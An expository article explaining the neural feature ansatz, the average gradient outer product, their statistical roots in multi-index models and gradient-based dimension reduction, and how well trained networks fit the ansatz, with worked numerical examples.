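# The neural feature ansatz and the average gradient outer product

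## Weights, features and gradients

The neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that training makes each layer of a neural network amplify the directions in its input to which the network's output is most sensitive. One matrix, computed from the layer's weights alone, measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Another, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. According to the ansatz, the first matrix is proportional to some power of the second. "Ansatz" is a physics term for a guessed form of solution, to be justified later if possible. A group of four at MIT and the University of California San Diego proposed this one in December 2022. Researchers have since debated how widely it holds, why it holds, and whether it explains learning or only describes its result.

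In this literature, a feature is a direction or pattern in a layer's input that the model uses for prediction. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a network that must decide whether the person in a photograph wears glasses. Most of the pixels are irrelevant. The training images are labeled only "glasses" or "no glasses", but the network learns to rely on the upper part of the face and ignore the hair and chin. Feature learning is this process of finding the useful part of the input.

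### A layer and its feature matrix

A layer multiplies a list of numbers, the vector x, by a matrix of weights W and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the product. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer's output is the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, a single matrix could replace the whole stack of layers. Theorists still study these deep linear networks a good deal because they behave like real networks in many ways during training and can often be solved exactly, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

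A very small one is enough to show all the quantities that matter. Let it have two inputs and two layers, with

W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1),

where diag(2, 1) is the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first layer doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. The second does the same again. The network therefore computes f(x) = W₂W₁x = (4x₁, x₂).

To find how much a layer amplifies some direction, take a vector v of length one that points that way. Multiplication by W turns it into Wv, and the squared length of Wv is

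‖Wv‖² = vᵀ(WᵀW)v,

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. So WᵀW is all one needs in order to work out the amplification of every direction. This is the neural feature matrix (NFM). For the first layer of the example it is diag(4, 1): a unit step along x₁ comes out with squared length 4, a unit step along x₂ with squared length 1, and a unit step halfway between the two with squared length 2.5.

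The NFM leaves out any rotation that the layer applies to its output. If Q is a rotation, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. For example, rotating the first layer's output by 90 degrees moves the 2 to the lower left corner of the weight matrix, but the NFM is still diag(4, 1). Ignoring the rotation makes sense when studying what a layer selects from its input, because a rotation makes nothing larger or smaller, and in a linear network the next layer can undo it. With ReLU between the layers, the rotation affects what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the NFM doesn't fully describe the layer.

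Any matrix rotates the input (possibly with a reflection), stretches it along perpendicular axes, then rotates it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, which for W₁ are 2 and 1. The NFM keeps the input axes and the squares of the stretch factors. The axes are the NFM's eigenvectors, the directions it rescales without turning, and the squared factors, 4 and 1, are its eigenvalues.

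### Gradients and the average gradient outer product

The NFM describes only one layer, whereas derivatives measure how much the whole network's output depends on a direction. When the output is a single number, the gradient ∇f(x) is the list of its partial derivatives at x, one for each input coordinate. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that coordinate alone changes. When there are several outputs, each has its own gradient, and these gradients are the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, J(x). A small step δ away from x changes the output by about J(x)δ.

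The squared length of that change is δᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. Averaging it over the n points of a dataset gives δᵀ(AGOP)δ, with

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ).

With a single output, each term of the sum is the gradient, written as a column, times itself, written as a row. This is an outer product, hence the name. Because each term multiplies the gradient by itself, a rise in the output at one data point cannot cancel a fall at another.

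In the example the Jacobian is diag(4, 1) at every point, so the AGOP is diag(16, 1). A step of 0.1 along x₁ changes the output by 0.4, and the square of this change, 0.16, is 16 times the square of the step. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the eigenvector of the AGOP with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change in the data affects the output most, on average over the data points. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared change in the output per unit of squared step along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is zero, small steps in that direction from any data point do not change the output.

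A diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared partial derivative with respect to one input coordinate, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains. An off-diagonal entry is the average product of the partial derivatives with respect to two coordinates. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has gradient (1, 1) everywhere, so all four entries of its AGOP equal 1. The diagonal alone can mislead here, because it suggests two inputs that matter equally, while the eigenvectors show that the only feature is their sum. The function changes along (1, 1), which has eigenvalue 2, but not along (1, −1), which raises one input by as much as it lowers the other.

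The linear network's Jacobian is the same at every input, so averaging was unnecessary. With a ReLU between the two layers, the output becomes 4x₁ when x₁ is positive and zero otherwise, and likewise for x₂. If each coordinate is positive at half of the data points, the AGOP becomes diag(8, ½). Its diagonal entries are half as large as before, but their ratio is still 16 to 1. This is one reason why the ansatz requires the matrices to be only proportional, not equal.

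Each hidden layer also has an AGOP. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) uses h(x) for the input to a given layer, treats the network from that layer onward as a function of h, and takes gradients with respect to h instead of x. In the linear example, the second layer receives h = W₁x and returns W₂h. Its Jacobian is W₂, so its AGOP and NFM are both diag(4, 1).

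For the first layer, the NFM, diag(4, 1), is the square root of the AGOP, diag(16, 1). The definitions don't require this relation. The AGOP depends only on the function, so one can compute it for any differentiable predictor, with or without layers. The NFM depends on which weights the network uses to compute the function, and other weights also give (4x₁, x₂). If W₁ = diag(4, 1) and the second layer is the identity, the first-layer NFM is diag(16, 1), equal to the AGOP. If the first layer is the identity and the second is diag(4, 1), the NFM is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. If trained networks satisfy the ansatz, something in training must favour some choices of weights over others that compute the same function.

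The AGOP is computed from the model's gradients, so it reflects the model's mistakes. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) distinguishes it in its glossary from the expected gradient outer product (EGOP), which uses the gradients of the true target function and averages over the whole data distribution. Statisticians were estimating the EGOP from data well before anyone connected it with neural networks. The two matrices are close only to the extent that the model's gradients resemble the target's.

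### Gradient descent and weight decay

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training labels. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the data fixed, then moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction and repeats. The gradients in the AGOP are instead taken with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. Most of the theory of the ansatz is an attempt to connect these two kinds of gradient.

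Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. In the form that Boix-Adsera and colleagues use, training minimises

loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is that every step of gradient descent also shrinks each weight by a small fraction.

Weight decay is one thing that can determine how the two layers split the product. With W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1), the squared weights add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. With diag(4, 1) in one layer and the identity in the other, they add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19. No pair of matrices with the same product has a sum below 10, and the pairs that reach 10 differ from the first example only by a rotation between the layers, which does not change the NFM. So among two-layer linear networks that compute (4x₁, x₂), those with the smallest sum of squared weights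 all have the NFM diag(4, 1).

These minimum-norm networks are balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so the two layers have the same singular values. The AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Substituting W₁W₁ᵀ for W₂ᵀW₂ gives W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁, which is the square of the NFM, so the NFM is the square root of the AGOP. Real networks have nonlinearities and rarely start balanced, so the argument leaves much unsettled for them.

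### Kernel ridge regression and the two regimes of training

A good deal of the work on the ansatz uses a much older kind of predictor, the kernel machine. A kernel k(x, z) is a measure of similarity between two inputs. The Laplace kernel, for instance, is exp(−‖x − z‖/L): it equals 1 when the points coincide and decays with the distance between them, at a rate that the bandwidth L sets. Kernel ridge regression predicts by weighted similarity to the training points,

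f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

and chooses the weights αᵢ so as to minimise the squared error on the training data plus λ times a measure of the function's complexity. The penalty plays the same part here as weight decay does in a network. The best weights have an exact formula, α = (k(X, X) + λI)⁻¹y, where k(X, X) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training points, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. One solves a system of linear equations and is done. There is no random start and no danger of stopping at a poor solution.

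The drawback of a kernel machine is that someone has to choose the similarity measure beforehand. The Laplace kernel gives every input direction the same importance, so two photographs of people with glasses count as dissimilar if their backgrounds differ. The remedy is to transform the inputs with a matrix W first and use k(Wx, Wz). The squared distance inside the kernel is then (x − z)ᵀWᵀW(x − z), where WᵀW is the NFM of a layer with weights W. With W = diag(2, 1) and L = 1, two points one unit apart along x₁ have similarity 0.14, while two points one unit apart along x₂ have similarity 0.37. The plain kernel would give both pairs 0.37. A kernel machine that could find a good W from the data would be learning features.

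Neural networks do not always learn features. If a network is very wide and its initial weights have the conventional scale, it can fit the labels by changing many weights very slightly, and its hidden representations stay almost as they were at random initialization. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues explain that, with squared error and small steps, a network in this regime ends up as kernel ridge regression with a kernel fixed in advance by its architecture. If the network's output is scaled down, the weights have to move further to fit the same labels, and the representations change too. This is the rich, or feature-learning, regime. Simon and colleagues also reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and gathered around the directions of the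 three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that, once a wide network trains stably and every layer takes part, the only remaining choice is the size of the updates to the hidden representations. Lazy training is at the small end of this scale and rich training is at the large end. The ansatz concerns rich training. In a wide layer with independent random weights, the NFM is close to a multiple of the identity, which amplifies every direction equally, and lazy training leaves it that way.

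### Where the idea came from

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin introduced the ansatz in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, a preprint dated 29 December 2022. They took the gradient outer product from statistics, where it was used to select relevant variables, and compared it with W₁ᵀW₁ in fully connected networks, where every input of a layer feeds every neuron in it. They first stated the ansatz loosely, writing that the two matrices "capture similar sets of features", and only for the first layer. A 2023 revision extended it to all layers. They also reasoned that if networks learn features through the AGOP, a kernel machine can use the same matrix to reweight its inputs, and they built an algorithm that does so, the recursive feature machine.

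Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues published the journal version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, in *Science* in March 2024 (volume 383, pages 1461 to 1467). It extended the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformer-based language models. The new title also made a stronger claim, since a mechanism is more than a correlation between two matrices. Belkin was more careful in the university's announcement and spoke of explaining "at least some" of how networks select what matters. *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, which Belkin co-wrote a year later, describes the ansatz as an educated guess without a theoretical basis. Simon and colleagues (2026) class the ansatz with the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to those of Kepler and Hooke.

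## Estimating relevant directions from gradients in statistics

Statisticians came to the gradient outer product through regression. Suppose a response y depends on many inputs, x₁ to x_d, but only through a few linear combinations of them. For example, a patient's risk of a disease might depend on fifty measurements only through two weighted sums. If we knew the weights, we could replace a regression in fifty variables with one in two, which needs far less data. The problem is to find the weights without knowing how the response depends on the sums.

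### The multi-index model

The usual formulation is the multi-index model,

f(x) = E[y | x] = g(Ux),

where f(x) is the average response at input x, U is a matrix with r rows and d columns, and the link function g is unknown. The rows of U have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and r is much smaller than d. With r = 1 this is the single-index model.

No amount of data can determine U, because one can rotate its rows among themselves and absorb the rotation into g. The rotation doesn't change the span of the rows, so the methods estimate the span instead. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define the target as the intersection of all subspaces for which the mean of y depends only on the input's projection onto the subspace. Under mild conditions, for instance when the possible inputs form an open convex set, the intersection also has this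 property and is therefore the smallest such subspace. It is called the central mean subspace because it only has to capture how the mean of y depends on the input, though much recent work on kernels calls it the central subspace. It excludes any input variable that affects only the scatter of y around its mean.

Gradients lead to this subspace almost at once. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇g(Ux),

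so the gradient at every point is a combination of the rows of U. The expected gradient outer product is therefore

EGOP = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ] = Uᵀ E[∇g(Ux)∇g(Ux)ᵀ] U.

If v is perpendicular to every row of U, then Uv = 0, so the EGOP maps v to zero. Since the EGOP is symmetric, its range lies inside the central subspace.

The range is the whole subspace. Suppose some direction w in the subspace had wᵀ(EGOP)w = 0. This number is the average of (wᵀ∇f(x))², the squared slope of f along w, so it is zero only if the slope is zero at almost every input. Then f would not vary along w, and one could drop w from the model, so the subspace would not have been the smallest. Bruna and Hsu note that the step from zero slope to no variation holds if the possible values of Ux form a convex region. Without some such condition, the step can fail. For example, if the inputs come in two separate clusters, with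 f equal to 0 on one and 1 on the other, every gradient is zero although f depends on the input.

### A product of two inputs

For f(x) = x₁x₂ with d independent standard Gaussian inputs, the central subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), and its average is zero because x₁ and x₂ both have mean zero.

The oldest gradient methods fail in this case because they estimate the average gradient itself. The best known is Härdle and Stoker's average derivative estimator of 1989. With Gaussian inputs there is a much simpler version, because the average gradient equals E[yx] by Stein's lemma. One multiplies each input vector by its response and takes the mean, without computing any derivatives. Bruna and Hsu show that when the average gradient is not zero, a sample much larger than d is enough for an accurate estimate. For x₁x₂, whose average gradient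 is zero, the method returns only noise, however large the sample.

Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, estimates how the average input depends on y. It sorts the data by y, cuts them into slices, averages the input vectors within each slice, and looks for the directions in which these averages differ. Here the slice with y near 1 consists of points along the two branches of a hyperbola, one in the quadrant where both inputs are positive and the other where both are negative. The points in this slice average to the origin, as do those in every other slice, because (x₁, x₂) and (−x₁, −x₂) have the same product and the same probability density. The method therefore finds no relevant directions, since the slice averages are all the same.

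The outer product of the gradient has diagonal entries x₂² and x₁² and off-diagonal entries x₁x₂, which average to 1, 1 and 0. The EGOP is therefore the identity matrix on the first two coordinates and zero elsewhere, so its range is exactly the relevant plane. It recovers this plane because the gradients are squared before averaging, which keeps opposite signs from cancelling.

A second method of Li's, principal Hessian directions, also works in this case. It estimates the average matrix of second derivatives, which for x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 1 and −1 in the relevant plane. But it misses the relevant direction of x₁³ − 3x₁, whose first and second derivatives both average zero. The squared derivative averages 18, so the EGOP detects that direction. All of these shortcuts also depend on the inputs being Gaussian or close to it, whereas the argument for the EGOP does not.

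### Local linear fits

A statistician who has only pairs of x and y does not know f, and so has to estimate its gradients. In engineering, f is often known. It may be a computer simulation whose derivatives can be calculated, the case treated in Paul Constantine's 2015 book *Active Subspaces*. One runs the simulation at random inputs, averages the outer products of the gradients, and keeps the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The other eigenvalues can be small rather than zero. With standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error from ignoring their directions is at most the sum of those eigenvalues. The AGOP of a trained network can be computed directly too, since the network is a known function.

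The natural way is to fit a straight line, or its many-dimensional counterpart, near each data point. Around the point xᵢ one chooses a window of radius h and finds the intercept a and slope vector b that minimise

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − a − bᵀ(xⱼ − xᵢ))²,

where the weight wᵢⱼ falls with the distance between xⱼ and xᵢ and is zero outside the window. The slope b is the estimate of ∇f(xᵢ). Then one averages the outer products bbᵀ over all the data points and takes the r leading eigenvectors.

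This works well with three inputs but badly with thirty. A fit with d slopes and an intercept needs at least d + 1 points in its window. Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001) explain in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* that the radius must therefore be at least of order n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size, and that the error of the estimated gradient is of the same order. A window that is too wide averages over regions where f has different slopes, and later averaging does not remove that error. With ten inputs, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data, an example of the curse of dimensionality. By comparison, the error of an ordinary mean shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it.

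### Reshaping the window

Hristache and colleagues found a way around the shortage of neighbours. If the central subspace were known, one could use windows that are narrow along it and very long in every other direction, because f is constant in those other directions and distant points there are as useful as near ones. The subspace is unknown, but a rough first estimate gives some information about it. Their procedure runs as follows.

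1. Estimate the gradient at every data point with round windows.
2. Multiply the estimated gradients by each of several test functions of x and average over the data. Each test function gives one vector. Call the matrix with these vectors as columns B.
3. Replace the round windows with ellipsoids, the sets of x where ‖S(x − xᵢ)‖ ≤ h, with S = (I + ρ⁻²BBᵀ)^(1/2).
4. Make ρ a little smaller and h a little larger, and fit the gradients again.

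The window extends a distance h in directions where BBᵀ is zero, but only about h/10 in directions where BBᵀ has eigenvalue 1 and ρ = 0.1. The procedure stops when ρ falls to n^(−1/3), which takes about 2 log n rounds, or 13 for a sample of 800.

The matrix BBᵀ is a substitute for the EGOP and generally differs from it. With the constant as the only test function, B is the average gradient, which is zero for x₁x₂. Adding the coordinates as test functions solves this problem, because the average of x₁∇f is (0, 1, 0, …) and the average of x₂∇f is (1, 0, 0, …), which together span the plane. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ also requires squares as test functions. Hristache and colleagues used all products of up to two coordinates, which did better in their simulations than the coordinates alone. With enough test functions, BBᵀ approaches the EGOP, but a few are enough to find the subspace.

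The first round has an error of order n^(−1/4) for d ≤ 4 inputs and n^(−1/d) for more. If r is at most 3, the last round has an error of order n^(−1/2) for any number of inputs. The theorem also assumes independent Gaussian noise, a link function with bounded second derivatives, and inputs spread out enough for every local fit to be well defined. The limit on r comes from the number of points in each window. By the last round, the windows have a length of order 1 in the irrelevant directions and a width of order n^(−1/3) in the r relevant ones, so each holds about n^(1−r/3) points. This number grows with n for r = 2, stays constant for r = 3, and falls below one for r = 4. With more than three relevant directions, the procedure still runs, but the theorem no longer gives the n^(−1/2) rate.

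In their simulations, iteration helped most where the first estimate was worst. With two relevant directions among 50 inputs and 800 observations, the average loss fell from 0.62 after the first round to 0.06 after the last, on a scale where 1 means that the estimate misses the relevant directions entirely. A variant of sliced inverse regression scored 0.27 and principal Hessian directions 0.32, but Hristache and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs were not Gaussian, which put both methods at a disadvantage. Iteration helped less with 10 inputs and only 100 observations, where the loss fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and had stopped falling by the eighth round.

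Xia, Tong and colleagues (2002), in *An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space*, used the same local fits. The simpler method, called outer product of gradients (OPG), averages the outer products of the fitted slopes and takes eigenvectors. Their main proposal, minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), writes the slope at each point as Uᵀb, where the unknown U is shared by all the windows and b has only r free numbers. It chooses U and all the local intercepts and slopes together to minimise the total squared error, rather than taking eigenvectors afterwards. MAVE can estimate the directions at the faster rate with windows of the best width for estimating g, whereas most earlier methods needed narrower ones.

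Both methods find directions along which the mean of y changes. *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions* instead takes the outer product of gradients of the conditional density of y, so it also finds directions that affect only the spread of y. It borrows the reshaped windows of Hristache and colleagues to do this.

### Cruder gradients, and smoother ones

Fitting a line at every point means solving a system of d + 1 equations n times, and in the iterative scheme n times per round. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, asked how much of this work is necessary. They first estimate f by a simple weighted average of the responses near x, with a bandwidth h. Then they move a distance t up and down each coordinate and take the difference,

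(f̂(x + teᵢ) − f̂(x − teᵢ)) / 2t,

where eᵢ is the unit vector along coordinate i. If too few data points lie near either end, they set the entry to zero. The outer products of these crude gradients, averaged over the data, estimate the EGOP without any matrix inversion.

They proved that the estimator is consistent, so it converges to the true matrix as the sample grows. The proof requires h and t to shrink to zero, with h shrinking faster than t², and nh^d t⁴ to grow faster than log n. One choice that satisfies these conditions is h proportional to n^(−1/(2(d+1))) and t proportional to h^(1/4). For 50 inputs, the bandwidth h is then proportional to n^(−1/102), so going from one observation to 10,000 shrinks it by only 9 per cent. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about any sample one could collect, and the case for the method in high dimensions rests on experiments.

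In those experiments, Trivedi and colleagues used the matrix in a new way, to measure distances. They took (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) as the squared distance between x and z, where M is the estimated EGOP, and then ran nearest-neighbour and kernel regression as usual. They chose this over projecting the data onto a subspace because in practice a response rarely ignores any direction completely. The resulting kernel is the weighted kernel of the previous section, for a layer whose neural feature matrix equals the EGOP. On artificial data with 50 inputs of very unequal importance, regression with this distance predicted better than regression with the ordinary one, as did a simpler method that only rescales each coordinate by its estimated slope. Rotating the inputs, so that no single coordinate was the important one, removed much of the simpler method's advantage but hardly any of the EGOP's. *The Expected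 Jacobian Outerproduct* (Trivedi and Wang, 2020) later extended the matrix to classification with several classes, using the Jacobian in place of the gradient.

*Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2023) achieves a fast rate without iteration by estimating the gradient of a smoothed version of f instead of the gradient of f itself. Smoothing f with an isotropic Gaussian changes its values, and so changes the outer-product matrix, but the smoothed function still depends on x only through Ux, so its gradients still lie in the central subspace. The window therefore need not shrink as the sample grows, because the error that wide windows cause in other methods does not affect the directions here.

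The resulting error is C·n^(−1/2) for a broad class of input distributions with Gaussian or heavier tails, and the number of directions is not limited to three. The proof assumes that the density of the inputs is known, which it seldom is in applications. The constant C also depends on the dimension d, and for Gaussian inputs and a polynomial link of degree q it grows like d^q. Keeping the bound at a fixed level therefore requires a sample that grows like d^(2q), which for the product x₁x₂ among 100 inputs means a constant multiple of 100 million. This upper bound may be pessimistic, but it shows that the exponent of n alone is a poor guide to the sample size needed.

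### The present state, and the return of the iteration

For Gaussian inputs, the theory is now quite precise. An exhaustive search over all subspaces would need on the order of dr/ε² observations to reach an error of ε, but it is computationally infeasible. For feasible methods, the survey by Bruna and Hsu relates the required sample size to the shape of the link function. In the single-index case, the information exponent is the lowest degree at which y correlates with a Hermite polynomial in the relevant direction. Hermite polynomials are a natural basis for functions of Gaussian variables. The exponent is 3 for x₁³ − 3x₁, which is itself a Hermite polynomial. When the exponent is p, the best algorithms that use such correlations need on the order of d^(p/2) observations.

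Transforming y first often reduces the sample size needed. Principal Hessian directions fail on the response x₁³ − 3x₁ but succeed on its square, which correlates with x₁² − 1, and a sample proportional to d is then enough. Minimising the exponent over all transformations of y gives what Bruna and Hsu call the generative exponent, k. A sample of order d^(k/2) is then sufficient, and a large class of efficient algorithms, including spectral methods and gradient descent, requires at least that order. When k is greater than 2, these algorithms need more data than the exhaustive search.

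When the inputs are not Gaussian, gradient-based methods are still attractive because they recover the whole subspace under weak assumptions. Their main drawback, according to Bruna and Hsu, is still the difficulty of estimating gradients efficiently in high dimensions. One response has been to fit a single kernel machine to all the data, instead of n local models, and compute its gradients with an exact formula. Bruna and Hsu describe the recursive feature machine of Radhakrishnan and colleagues as a combination of this approach with the refinement of Hristache and colleagues. Both methods repeatedly estimate the function, average products of its gradients, and use the result to change which points count as near in the next estimate.

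The 2001 method estimates a subspace but leaves prediction to a later regression. It also cannot be applied to images, because each window must contain more data points than there are inputs, and a colour photograph 96 pixels square has 27,648 inputs. A kernel machine has no such minimum. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that the gradients of one ordinary kernel fit can reveal the subspace before the fit predicts well.

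The identity matrix in S keeps the older scheme's windows finite in every direction, so the second round can still detect a direction that the first round missed. When a kernel is reweighted by the AGOP alone, a direction that gets zero weight cannot be recovered. The next kernel ignores that direction, so the next function is constant along it, its gradients have no component in that direction, and the weight stays zero.

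## What the neural feature ansatz says and how well trained networks fit it

Anyone with a trained network's weights and a sample of the data can compute a layer's NFM and AGOP and check whether they match.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, state the ansatz for every layer of a fully connected network. For a layer with weights W, the claim is that throughout training

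WᵀW ∝ AGOP,

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor" and the AGOP is the one for that layer's input. Later work allows a power of the AGOP:

WᵀW ∝ AGOPˢ, for some s > 0.

Raising a matrix of this kind to the power s does not change its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to the power s. Under the ansatz, the NFM and the AGOP therefore have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are related by a power law. If the output is 16 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, the layer amplifies that direction 16ˢ times as much, with both sensitivity and amplification measured in squared terms.

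The 2022 statement has s = 1, but the small linear network in the first section, with NFM diag(4, 1) and AGOP diag(16, 1), needs s = ½. Tansley and colleagues say the *Science* paper proposed this value and proved it for two-layer linear networks with balanced starting weights. They also prove that a network with L linear layers needs s = 1/L, because balanced layers share the stretching equally. Their proof does not give the exponent for nonlinear networks.

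The proportionality is expected to be only approximate in practice. *Feature learning as alignment* defines the ansatz as a similarity score close to 1 between the two matrices, and notes that how far real networks fall short of 1 depends on the architecture and the training. Some small nonlinear networks fit their target perfectly even though their WᵀW is not proportional to any power of the AGOP. The Features at Convergence Theorem gives an exact formula for WᵀW, but it holds only where training with weight decay has converged.

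### Patches and tokens

A convolutional layer applies one small weight matrix at many places in an image. It cuts the image into overlapping patches, for instance of 3 by 3 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same W. With three colour channels, such a patch is a list of 27 numbers, so the NFM is 27 by 27 however large the image is. To get an AGOP of the same size, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, write the network as a function of its m patches,

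f(x) = g(Wx₁, Wx₂, …, Wxₘ).

Beaglehole and colleagues differentiate the output with respect to one patch at a time, treating patches as separate inputs even where they share pixels, and sum the outer products over all patches and images. Under the ansatz, the layer amplifies the patterns within a patch that most change the output, wherever the patch lies in the image. They expect this to hold after at least one pass through the training data (one epoch).

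Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, such as words or characters, and represent each token as a vector. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Its output for each token is a weighted sum of the values, with weights set by the queries and keys. *Feature learning as alignment* computes a separate NFM, AGOP and score for each of the three matrices, averaging the AGOP over token positions as well as over the data. The same token vector enters all three matrices, so each AGOP counts only the part of the output's sensitivity that passes through its own matrix.

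### The weights appear on both sides

Let h be a layer's input and z = Wh its output before the nonlinearity. Let f(h) be the network's output as a function of h, and g(z) the same output as a function of z, so that f(h) = g(Wh). By the chain rule, ∇f(h) = Wᵀ∇g(z). The outer product of this gradient with itself is Wᵀ∇g(z)∇g(z)ᵀW. Since W is the same for every data point, it comes out of the average:

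AGOP = Wᵀ [(1/n) Σᵢ ∇g(zᵢ)∇g(zᵢ)ᵀ] W = WᵀKW.

The matrix K, the output-side gradient covariance, measures how strongly the network's output responds to each direction in z. For the first layer of the small linear network, K is W₂ᵀW₂ = diag(4, 1), and WᵀKW is diag(16, 1), as before. The same formula holds for a convolution, with K summed over patches as well as data points.

So a test of the ansatz compares WᵀW with WᵀKW, and because W is in both, some of the agreement is automatic. If the layer ignores a direction v, then Wv = 0 and both matrices map v to zero. Everything beyond that depends on how K relates to W. With s = 1, the two matrices are proportional exactly when K treats all the outputs that W can produce alike, as a multiple of the identity would. With s = ½, K has to be proportional to WWᵀ on those outputs. In general it has to be proportional to (WWᵀ) raised to the power 1/s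 − 1, which follows from the identity

(WᵀW)^(1/s) = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)^(1/s − 1)W.

In words, for s below 1 the later layers have to respond most strongly to the outputs that this layer already makes largest.

When a layer responds to a single input direction v, the ansatz holds for any K that does not make WᵀKW zero. In this case W = avᵀ for some vector a, so WᵀW = ‖a‖²vvᵀ and WᵀKW = (aᵀKa)vvᵀ, which are proportional for any exponent. A layer whose weights are close to this form will get a high score even if K has no particular relation to W. Networks that start from very small weights and learn a single yes-or-no label could plausibly end up near this form, so a high score for such a network needs a check on K before it counts as evidence for the ansatz.

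### Scores and baselines

Two similarity scores are in common use. The cosine similarity of matrices A and B is

cos(A, B) = tr(AᵀB) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where tr(AᵀB) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. It ignores the overall scale, equals 1 only when the matrices are proportional, and is never negative for an NFM and an AGOP. The Pearson correlation is the same quantity after one subtracts from each matrix the mean of its entries.

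Subtracting the mean matters when the entries are mostly positive. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, because no number is negative, but a Pearson correlation close to zero. Researchers who work with images often compare only the diagonals of the two matrices, which contain no negative entries, so the cosine would overstate how well the ansatz fits. In large matrices with positive and negative entries that average to about zero, the two scores are nearly equal.

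Both scores can be high even when the exponent is wrong. In the small linear network the right exponent is ½, yet with s = 1 the cosine between diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1) is 65/√(17 × 257), or 0.98, and the Pearson correlation is also 0.98. With s = ¼ the cosine is again 0.98. A score this high shows that the matrices are similar but is weak evidence for the power law.

The scores also depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues. The matrices diag(10, 1, 0) and diag(10, 0, 1) have the same top eigenvector but orthogonal second eigenvectors, and their cosine similarity is still 0.99. A network might rely on several weaker features whose order of importance differs greatly between its NFM and AGOP, and this would barely lower the score.

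For these reasons, a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a network lacking the claimed structure would get. A natural comparison is the same network before training, when a wide layer's NFM is close to a multiple of the identity. The cosine between the identity and a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue is 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. That is 0.03 for 1,024 inputs and 0.19 for a patch of 27 numbers, so a score of 0.9 is more impressive in the layer with 1,024 inputs. Raising the AGOP to a small power increases the baseline considerably because it brings the eigenvalues closer together. For example, the identity has a cosine of 0.75 with diag(16, 1) but 0.97 with its fifth root.

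Tansley and colleagues' experiments show this effect. They trained a network with five linear layers followed by a ReLU output layer, and compared the first layer's NFM with the fifth root of the AGOP, which covered only the linear layers. The cosine was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after, so most of the fit was there from the start. Training did improve it, but one could conclude nothing from a score of 0.92 alone for a trained network of this kind.

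Another baseline keeps the trained weights and scrambles K. *Feature learning as alignment* describes a network with two hidden layers that learned the target

y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁

from 384 examples with 32 Gaussian inputs each, 27 of them irrelevant. The cosine between the first layer's NFM and AGOP was 0.93 at the end of training. K was far from the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, so the match was not of the trivial kind. When the experimenters replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the cosine fell to 0.53. The shared W therefore accounts for a score of about 0.53 here, and the way in which training had oriented K relative to W accounts for the rest.

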